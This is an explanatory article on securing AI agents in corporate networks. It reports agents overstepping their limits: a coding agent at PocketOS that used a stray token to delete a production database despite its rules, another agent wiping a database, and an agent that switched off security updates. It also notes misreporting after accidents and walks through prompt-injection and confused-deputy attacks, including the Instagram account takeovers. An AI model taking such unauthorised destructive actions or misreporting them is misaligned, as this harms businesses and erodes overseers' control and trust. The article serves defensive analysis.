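# Security for AI agents inside corporate networks, and why investors fund it

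## How AI agents come to act inside a company's systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can choose and carry out actions in other software as well as produce text. A company that deploys an agent gives it credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity. Existing security tools mostly check who is making a request, not whether the action fits the agent's task. Investors expect companies to pay to close that gap, and they have funded startups whose products find, limit, monitor and stop agents.

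Agents already answer customers, write software and help security teams. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early deployments as repeating an old habit of putting features first and security afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out paying refunds.

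### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support, and a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The software around the model, often called a harness, gives the model the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, such as "look up an order" and "issue a refund", with a description of each. The model reads all of this as text. At this point the shop can already check whether the customer has logged in and owns the account she writes from, and whether her message contains anything that looks like an instruction to the agent.

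The model then picks a tool and writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details, such as the order number (4417) and the amount (60 dollars). The harness, not the model, carries out the request. A check just before this step is more useful than most, because the whole action is visible and nothing has happened yet. A program can compare the request with a rule (refunds above 100 dollars need a person's review) or with the conversation that led to it.

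Next, the tool contacts the payment system and presents a credential. The payment system checks that the credential is genuine and still valid, and that its scope, meaning the set of actions and resources it permits, includes refunds. Most existing access control happens at this step. Before it pays, the payment system can also check whether order 4417 belongs to this customer, whether she paid at least 60 dollars for it, and whether she has already received a refund.

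The result, a confirmation or an error, returns as text to the model, which then selects the next step, such as emailing the customer, trying again or closing the ticket. The shop can screen that text, which is worth doing because a tool can return instructions along with its data. The shop can also read the log, but only after the money has been sent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms: the software takes in instructions, fetches more context, processes it, may act, and returns a response, and it may call the model several times along the way.

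Products vary a good deal in how much the model decides. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from level 0, where the system gives a single answer to a single request, to level 4, where it plans, acts and learns continuously. A support tool that follows a preset sequence and uses the model only to find the order number would be at about level 2. The shop's agent, which decides for itself whether to look something up, refund or refuse, is closer to level 3. The survey rates the security risk as moderate at level 2 and high at level 3.

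### How an agent gets its access

The refund tool needs a credential, and the quickest way to supply one is to lend the agent an employee's login. A developer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop may do this almost without deciding to, because the agent works inside her user account. It can then open whatever she can open, and everything it does is recorded under her name. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody reading the logs can tell the agent's actions from the employee's. This is a serious defect for a bank or a hospital, which may have to prove who approved a payment or shared a health record.

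A company can give an agent a shared key, a long string of characters that a service accepts from whoever sends it. According to NIST, this is often the fastest way to get a trial agent running. The key does not prove who is sending it, so a thief can use it as well as the agent can. It also tends to give access to everything the service offers, with no way to limit the agent to issuing refunds, for example. People leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where other people find them. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may find them too.

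The slower way is to give the agent its own identity, which is an entry in a company register with its own credential and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates the agent. This is a type of non-human identity, the security term for any account, key or certificate that belongs to software. The log can then show that the refund agent acted, and for whom. The six agencies want companies to keep such a register and refuse any agent not listed in it. An identity only establishes who is making a request, so a correctly identified refund agent can still refund the wrong order.

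Companies that choose this course have little finished guidance to follow. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent. In mid-November, the project page for *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still listed the status as soliciting comments.

Besides credentials, an agent needs a connection to each system it uses. Many agents now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, since one standard connection replaces a custom one for each system. A company or software vendor writes a small server for, say, the order database. The server publishes a list of the tools it offers, and any agent that supports the protocol can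 call them. For authorization, MCP relies mainly on OAuth, an older standard for issuing limited access tokens, and the July 2026 revision is meant to fit more closely with the way companies already use OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each added server increases the security risk, because it extends what the agent can reach and its tool descriptions become text that the model reads. The agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which gives attackers a reason to write them.

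It also matters which copy of a system the agent can reach. Software teams keep a test environment, where mistakes do little harm, separate from production, the live system that handles real customers and money. The agencies advise companies to try agents in a sandbox, a closed-off space for experiments, before letting them into production, and then to widen their access in phases. These safeguards depend on the agent's credentials. If the key it holds for a test job also opens production, the agent can act there too.

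The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Companies constantly break this rule with ordinary software, and the agencies give examples of the same error with agents, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Even companies that try to follow the rule will find it harder with agents, because they have to know in advance what a task will involve, and an agent works that out as it goes. Booth and colleagues leave open the question of how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The refund desk's agent can be restricted reasonably well by letting it only look up orders, refund up to a limit, and send email from one address. It is much less clear what access to withhold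 from a coding agent told to find out why the website is slow.

None of this helps with agents that the company does not know it has. Shadow AI means AI tools and agents that employees use without the company's approval or knowledge. Fortune (2026), in an article about an AI-governance startup's funding round, cited research suggesting that around 70% of organizations believe they have some. Because that figure measures belief, it is a poor guide to how many unapproved agents are running or what they can access. But anyone who can call a model through its programming interface can make an agent without going through the IT department.

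### Why controls for people and programs fit agents badly

Companies built their access controls for two kinds of user, employees and conventional programs. An employee joins, receives an account, changes jobs and eventually leaves, and a manager can ask her why she did something. A conventional program may run for months under one service account, and an engineer can read its code to see which operations it will attempt. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for Aurite AI, a vendor of agent controls, argue that an agent matches neither. It may exist only for the length of a single task. A model chooses the agent's actions and the details of each call while it runs, so the code does not reveal what it will do. The agencies add that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. An agent running in a loop may also respond to an error message by trying again or looking for another route, whereas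 a person would read the message and stop.

This leaves two gaps. The first is that controls typically don't check the details of a request. A network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system doesn't limit which payments it may make, and a gateway, the program that screens traffic to such a system, typically permits or refuses a type of request without checking the amount or the recipient. The second is that controls don't connect one request to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that conventional authorization software decides each request on its own, based on whether the user may perform that action on that resource. An agent might, for example, have permission both to read a confidential price list and to email a supplier. Doing one after the other may leak the prices, but software that keeps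 no record of the first step has no basis for stopping the second.

Tallam also works for a company in this market, Kamiwaza, and neither paper measures how often the gaps cause harm. Oswal and Cadeddu say that their paper is not an evaluation, and Tallam tested the core of a policy engine but left a trial against live agents for later. Vendors make a stronger claim. MSSP Alert, a trade publication for security service providers, quoted the view that traditional tools are "architecturally blind" to agents' tool calls when it covered a product launch by WitnessAI, one of the startups. That goes too far, at least for the refund, because the payment system receives the call as an ordinary request and can refuse it like any other if someone has written a rule to do so.

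The government sources, which have no commercial stake, support part of the argument. The agencies warn that fixed permission checks often miss the context in which an agent decides, and that security tooling for agents has gaps. But they also want companies to handle agents within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline, and Fisher and Galluzzo regard shared logins, permanent keys and excessive access as the same problems identity management has had for decades. There is disagreement about how far agents need new products and how far they need companies to finally do what security staff have long asked of them, and a good deal of the investment case depends on the answer.

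### How things go wrong

An agent's mandate is what the company deploying it intends it to do. Its credentials usually let it do much more.

An agent can overstep its mandate even when all its credentials are valid and no attacker is involved. For example, a shop's agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might refund every customer because that is the fastest way to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they force the machine to restart.

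An outsider can also steer the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The owner of the broken lamp might add a line to her complaint telling the agent to refund her last ten orders too. The agent has the authority to issue those refunds even though she doesn't. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Employees can do this too. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

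Sometimes the system behind the agent is at fault because it carries out a request it should have refused. A payment system that never checks whether an order belongs to the customer will pay out on a stranger's order, however good the model is. The agencies describe a company that approves a support agent's access only once, when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, and the agent keeps using the old approval for sensitive account functions that should require fresh verification each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

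These scenarios are invented examples and don't indicate how often each problem occurs. The payment log may look identical in every case, with a valid credential and a completed refund, but the causes need different responses. A filter for hostile text doesn't stop an agent that exceeds its authority on its own. Narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether it acts on its own or is steered by an attacker, but they don't prevent the attempt. The missing check in the payment system is an ordinary software flaw that the company would have to fix even without an agent. Real incidents can combine several of these causes.

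### What the products do

Products in this category do four jobs. Some scan code, deployments, network traffic and credentials for agents that the company has not registered. Others review permissions by comparing what each agent can reach with what its work requires. Access control products issue, narrow and revoke the agent's credentials. Runtime enforcement products check an action just before it happens and allow it, block it or send it to a person.

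At the shop, the first three jobs are mostly done before the customer writes in, and only runtime enforcement can take account of order 4417 and the 60 dollars. It also most directly addresses the gap between a valid credential and an appropriate action. Doubtful cases can be sent to a person, but NIST stresses that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

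Vendors tend to start with one job and add others. WitnessAI already sold tools to uncover shadow AI and protect AI applications when it extended its platform to agents in January 2026, the same week it announced $58 million in new funding. Axios' *WitnessAI nabs $58M to secure enterprise AI* (2026) described the company as betting that agent security will soon be unavoidable, as businesses let their software act with less supervision.

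## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a production database

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved, and the agent overstepped its mandate with a valid credential. Unusually, both PocketOS and its hosting provider published accounts of the incident, but the only account of the agent's session comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. ABC News asked Cursor, the coding tool he was using, and Anthropic, which makes the underlying model, for comment, but its article, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), included no answer from either.

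### Nine seconds

Crane was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which he describes as the most capable model then on sale. The agent had a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

The agent searched for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know that it also permitted every other operation, including deletion.

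The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the operation name (volumeDelete) and the identifier of a volume, which turned out to hold production data. Abdelwahab confirms this in Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and explains that the API handled the request as it would one from any deployment script. Because the token was valid, the API deleted the volume without a confirmation step. Crane says this took nine seconds.

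Had a person deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours. The API had no such delay, and Railway's staff knew it. Eleven days earlier, another customer had used the same API call and deleted the wrong volume of two. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. That customer described the error as their own and didn't mention an agent.

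Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, but wiping a volume deletes all of them, according to documentation Crane quotes. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

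Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token has full control of everything. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (or a single environment within it), and specific permissions that a user grants to an outside app. The token in the file had account-wide access, the broadest level. He concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both men may be partly right, because except for the outside apps, the levels restrict where a token works and not which operations it allows. Even a token confined to PocketOS's production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

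### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Crane posted his account on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. He wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and much of the coverage kept reporting the data as lost. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's public incident tracker, under *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Even in late May, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, described some of the data as permanently lost.

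Railway recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane announced this on Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave ABC News the same account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message and says the data was restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab also says the API call had only made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable.

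Crane's statement is strong evidence because he had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers a day earlier. However, the claim that PocketOS recovered "all" its data comes from Railway, and no outsider has published a check. PocketOS most likely recovered all or nearly all of its data after about two days. The weekend disruption still affected small businesses that had never chosen to use an agent.

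Less reassuringly, Railway could give no answer for more than 30 hours, and then the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive stepped in. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of Leib's article. In the thread about the earlier deletion, nobody from Railway offered that customer the disaster backups.

Railway has since changed the API so that it also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May and named the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The change does not protect against commands that erase data inside an intact volume, a limit that matters for agents. Some time after the incident, a customer lost a database's contents to a DROP SCHEMA command, which erases tables from within the database, and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received.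 The answer in the forum thread (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*) was that Railway could not help because the volume was intact, the command was legitimate, and only backups made beforehand could have undone it.

### Five controls and the step where each would have worked

Nothing in this sequence was hard to prevent. The table follows the order of events and shows where each of five controls would have stopped the sequence or limited the damage.

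| Control | Point at which it works | What would have happened at PocketOS | Does it need an AI-specific product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stray secrets | The agent searches the files for a token | It finds none and cannot make the call | No; ordinary tools find and store secrets |
| Narrower token | Railway checks what the token permits | Railway refuses the deletion, if the token allows only domain changes | No, but Railway has to offer such a token |
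| Approval for destructive calls | Railway has the request but has not yet acted on it | A person sees the request and can refuse it | Not if Railway asks; a check on the agent's side may need one |
| Recoverable deletion | The volume has gone | PocketOS restores it within 48 hours, after a short outage | No |
| Separate backups | The volume and its attached backups have gone | PocketOS restores a recent copy from elsewhere and loses only newer data | No |

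Only the first three controls would have kept the database online. Of these, approval is the hardest to get right. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can write the request can probably supply the name too. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, are better as long as the agent can't read them. Approval also interrupts the automated scripts the API was built for, which may be why Railway chose a delay instead.

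PocketOS could have applied two of the controls without Railway's help: removing the old token and keeping its own backups somewhere else. ETC Maryland, a hosting company with a commercial interest in the advice, made the point about backups in its commentary on the case. A token that expired soon after Crane had finished with the domains would also have helped.

This counts against the argument that agents need a new class of security product. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Aaron Rose of the security vendor Check Point, who calls an agent "a new kind of identity" that needs its own account, minimal permissions, a behavioural baseline and a live audit trail. Security teams have long wanted most of that for ordinary service accounts. Vendors can reasonably reply that a company depends on dozens of outside services and can't make each of them add an undo option, whereas a check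 on its own agents would cover them all. Here, the check would have had to recognise that an ordinary-looking web request to a hosting company was about to destroy a database. Some products attempt this, but the PocketOS case doesn't show whether they work.

### Why the written rules did not hold

PocketOS had given the agent rules, including one in capitals never to guess. As the agent later quoted them, Cursor's own standing instructions also barred it from running destructive commands in git, which developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Crane presents the deletion as proof that both safeguards failed.

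The rules were only part of the text that the model read, so they couldn't block a request the way a token's scope can. They make some actions less likely, but no program checked the request against them before it went out. The wording also left gaps. A rule about git commands doesn't cover a web request to a hosting company, and a model can only obey an order not to guess if it recognises that it is guessing. Even a flat ban on deleting production data might have failed if the agent mistook the volume for a test one. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and he wants the limits built into tokens and APIs.

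Cursor advertised stronger protections than prompt instructions. Crane quotes documentation saying that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands or tool calls that might damage production, and he mentions a Plan Mode that limits the agent to reading until the user approves. He doesn't say whether either was switched on. By his account, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands when its user had told it not to run anything. Because that bug is in ordinary software, the company can fix it and test the fix, but rewording a prompt offers no comparable assurance.

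Other agents have ignored plainer instructions. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database in July 2025. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), its user had told it in plain language to leave production alone. That October, Replit (2025) announced that customers could recover deleted databases for seven days. Railway adopted much the same remedy six months later.

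### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply, which made the story famous, as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The model generated it afterwards, as it would any other text, with the rules, the command, the result and Crane's question in its context. An apologetic list of broken rules is a natural way to continue such a conversation. The model can reread what it did earlier in the session, but it has no record of the internal computation that led it to choose deletion. The explanation could be correct, but an incorrect one would probably sound just as convincing.

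A full session log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it made the call, but Crane's post reproduces only the command and the agent's explanation. Even a full log could not confirm the agent's claim that it "guessed". Abdelwahab's account, in which the agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else, is also an inference, because Railway received only the agent's request. Agents can also be wrong about simpler matters after an accident. Cyera reports that Replit's agent wrongly told its user that the database could not be recovered.

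The agent's real reason for deleting the volume would matter to anyone trying to improve the model. Clearer labels might have helped if the agent misidentified a production volume as a test one, but they would do little if it identified the volume correctly and deleted it anyway. The controls in the table work in either case. The token and the API call show that access control failed, even without the agent's explanation. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that the explanation was revealing and pointed to the same failure.

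### A second database, in July

In July 2026 a developer reported a similar accident on Reddit involving a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which he said had wiped his website's production database within ten minutes. The case is self-reported, and the fullest account is a Russian news item based on his post, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026).

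The developer had connected this agent directly to the production database, so it didn't have to search for a credential. The developer also let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to run a comparison that needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties first. The agent specified the production database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from outdated files, which reset all 22 tables and removed two of them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what had happened.

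The site was a personal project, and he could restore most of its contents from backups and other sources. The command, "migrate diff", sounds harmless, so a filter that looks for words like "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't have helped either, because the damage happened inside the database and the storage was never deleted. Read-only access or a separate test database would have prevented it.

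### How common such losses are

Nobody knows how often agents do damage without an attacker. The most ambitious count is Cyera's, for which Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026. They drew on the AI Incident Database (a public archive), the OECD's tracker, safety research, the security press and online threads where developers discuss failures. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases they regard as verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they say, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

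The figure of 188 is uncertain because the same study elsewhere uses it for a different count, the number of cases that involved corporate production environments. MrsBotatoPotato, a blogger who writes as one of the Cyera team, also uses it that way in *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*. The study's three categories contain 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218 and match neither total. Some cases may fall into two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so.

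The examples raise further doubts. They include stalled robotaxis, a Windows PC whose user said that Claude Code had deleted much of the drive, and a trader whose agent moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency between his own two wallets. A Sears chatbot exposed 3.7 million customer records, apparently because of a badly configured database rather than an agent's decision. Three cases of runaway spending, listed as separate, each cost exactly $47,000, so quite possibly one story was included more than once. PocketOS, the best-documented case, appears with an outcome that its founder had corrected a month earlier.

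Cyera also has a product to sell. Its July post on the "helpful agent problem" opens a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, a tool for controlling agents. The post argues that the data an agent can reach is the one part of the risk that a company can measure and limit, and protecting data is Cyera's business. This gives the company a reason to define the category broadly, though it doesn't make the cases false.

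The collection is still useful as a catalogue. Deletion is the largest group within real-world damage, with 65 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of them to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. PocketOS was therefore not an isolated case. They also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more accidents even if each agent were becoming safer, and press interest brings more reports. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about losses they can repair, which lowers the count. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many agents were running and what access they had.

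Surveys don't rely on public reports, but they have other problems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and more than half reported agents exceeding their permissions. According to Claw Times, the survey had 445 responses from IT and security staff in late 2025. Claw Times also reports that Zenity, a startup in this market, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, although the alliance analysed the answers itself. An "incident" in such a survey could range from a deleted database to an agent opening the wrong folder.

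## Meta's support assistant: a missing check behind the agent

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had built for people locked out of their accounts. Unlike the PocketOS incident, which involved no attacker, this one involved outsiders who exploited the assistant's access to Instagram's recovery system. Meta says the assistant worked and a check behind it failed, while much of the press and several security companies said hackers had talked the chatbot into misusing its access. A company buying security for its own agents needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different fix.

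### How the takeovers worked

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025. In March it began extending AI support, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the attacks.

The best outside view of the method is a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram, which Krebs on Security (2026) described. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. This mattered because the assistant apparently relied on location when deciding whom to help (Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, 2026). The attacker then started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to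 that address, which let the attacker set a new password.

Hackers used the method to put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed their haul was worth more than half a million dollars.

Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, the day the instructions began to spread widely on Telegram, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Misuse may have begun earlier, since Engadget cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March. Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the breach and cancelled outstanding reset links. Some people reported further takeovers after that, according to Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were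 hacked* (2026).

### How many accounts

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. It explained its counting method in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 people there. Meta counted an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, it lacked two-factor authentication (2FA, a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. An owner who had lost access to her old mailbox and gave the assistant a new address might look the same as a thief in Meta's records. SecurityWeek applies the same definition to the full 20,225. Whittaker wrote that Meta had notified "at least" that many people, which presents the figure as a minimum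 rather than a maximum.

The larger figure comes from internal Meta documents that the New York Times saw. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attacks affected roughly 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two totals don't conflict, because the larger one includes about 14,000 accounts that attackers targeted but failed to enter. Engadget added a correction on 10 June saying that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA without getting in, so many of the 14,000 probably had it. If both sets of figures are sound, attackers took over between 3,500 and 20,225 accounts.

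Meta's entry in Maine doesn't specify whether the total is worldwide. It probably includes people outside the United States, because Maine has about 0.4% of the American population but only 0.15% of the people Meta counted, and Nebraska's share is low too. The comparison is rough because attackers chose many accounts because of their names.

### Two explanations

In the first days, nearly everyone blamed the chatbot. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reported that attackers had "persuaded" it to reset credentials without independently verifying identity, and cited experts who classed the attack as prompt injection. Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, comparing the assistant to a support employee who falls for a con artist's story. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily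 handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) attributes the breach to a bot too eager to please.

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly verifying that the requester's email address matched the one on the account. When someone supplied an address that didn't match, the system sent a reset link there instead of rejecting the request. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

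Meta has obvious reasons to prefer this explanation. Its shares fell more than 5% after the news, and in early June it introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use for customer service. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta decided internally to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave its other AI products running. But Meta gave this explanation in formal notices to state officials, and it is unflattering to the company. The planned repair is also consistent with this explanation. Meta says that before relaunching the tool, it will fix the authentication check at Instagram's "recovery entry point" so that the system verifies the address before any reset begins. The letter includes no plan to retrain the assistant or give it new instructions.

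The hackers' video also shows less persuasion than the headlines suggest. The request was short and polite, with no hidden instruction or elaborate story, and the attacker lied only about who was asking. Prompt injection seems the wrong term, because the attacker was the assistant's user and openly asked for a service that the assistant existed to provide. Even in the Reuters article, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blamed the architecture, which gave the model privileged actions without matching access controls. His explanation is fairly close to Meta's own account.

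An employee could also have made the Meta assistant's mistake if the software accepted any address, and Fortra, a security vendor, lists bribing call-centre workers among the familiar ways to steal accounts. A human agent might still have verified the caller's identity, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* asserts that one would have.

The phrase "functioned as intended" in Meta's notice is informative only if one knows what Meta intended. If the assistant was instructed to confirm ownership before requesting a reset, then it failed too. If it wasn't, Meta relied on a single check, which had a bug. It is also unclear whether the assistant changed the address on file. In the video, the attacker links a new address to the account and receives a code, but Meta describes a reset link sent to an address that had never belonged to the account. Meta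 declined to give Reuters more detail, and no outsider has published an examination of the code or the chat logs.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers named this kind of failure the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose the file for its debugging notes. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer entered the name of the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He presumably had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than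 his and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler's failure required no persuasion. Hardy argues that its code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler had the customer's authority for the debugging notes and Tymshare's authority for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to a given file. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, while blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had a right to write there.

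Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have to hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. He couldn't do the same for the billing file because he wouldn't have a capability for it.

The Instagram attackers were in the same position as Tymshare's customer. They had no authority over the accounts they could name, but the recovery tool could start a reset for any account. Their request contained a username and an email address but no proof of a right to the account or the reset. Tymshare's operating system correctly checked the compiler's permission but did not check the customer's. Meta's letter, by contrast, implies that the design included the right check and that a bug defeated it, which would make the breach an ordinary software error as well as a confused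 deputy problem.

### Two ways to build a password reset

Account recovery is difficult for any access control system because the person asking can't log in. A company can let either the model or the account system decide whether that person owns the account.

Suppose the model decides whether a requester owns an account. It has a tool that takes a username and an email address and sends a reset link, and it is instructed to use the tool only when satisfied of ownership. It can consider the requester's story, location and answers to questions. The account system then carries out the assistant's request because the assistant's credential is valid. An attacker can keep rewording the request and needs to succeed only once. A better model would refuse attackers more often, but the company couldn't be sure that it always would. A second Next Web article, *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by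 asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, claims that once an agent has authority to act, security depends entirely on whether the agent can verify who is asking. That is true of this design, but a company can choose a different one.

In the other design, the assistant can send any request, but the account system compares the address in the request with the one on file and refuses if they differ. Better still, the tool could have no field for an address. The assistant would name the account, and the account system would send the link to the address it already holds. An attacker who completely manipulated the model could then only send the real owner an unwanted email. The link works rather like Hardy's capability, since it identifies the account and carries permission to set a new password, and only someone with access to the right mailbox receives it.

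Instagram already had one control of this second kind, and it worked. An account with 2FA required a second proof at login regardless of what the assistant had done, so a new password wasn't enough. Meta reported this in its notice, and the hackers who released the video said their method failed against every account with 2FA. Krebs on Security noted that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

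The strict design turns away people who have lost access to the email address on file as well as their account, and they may need help most. For them, the account system could accept another proof that it can check itself, such as a code sent to the phone number on file, or impose a waiting period and send a warning to the old address. The assistant can still explain the steps and collect the documents. Meta has a commercial reason to keep recovery easy, and it credits its support agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

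### Straiker's version

On 29 June Straiker (2026), a startup that sells security for AI agents, cited the breach when it announced a $64 million funding round. According to the announcement, Reuters found that attackers had "manipulated" the assistant into replacing the email addresses on accounts, bypassed 2FA and taken over more than 20,000 accounts without breaching Meta's core systems.

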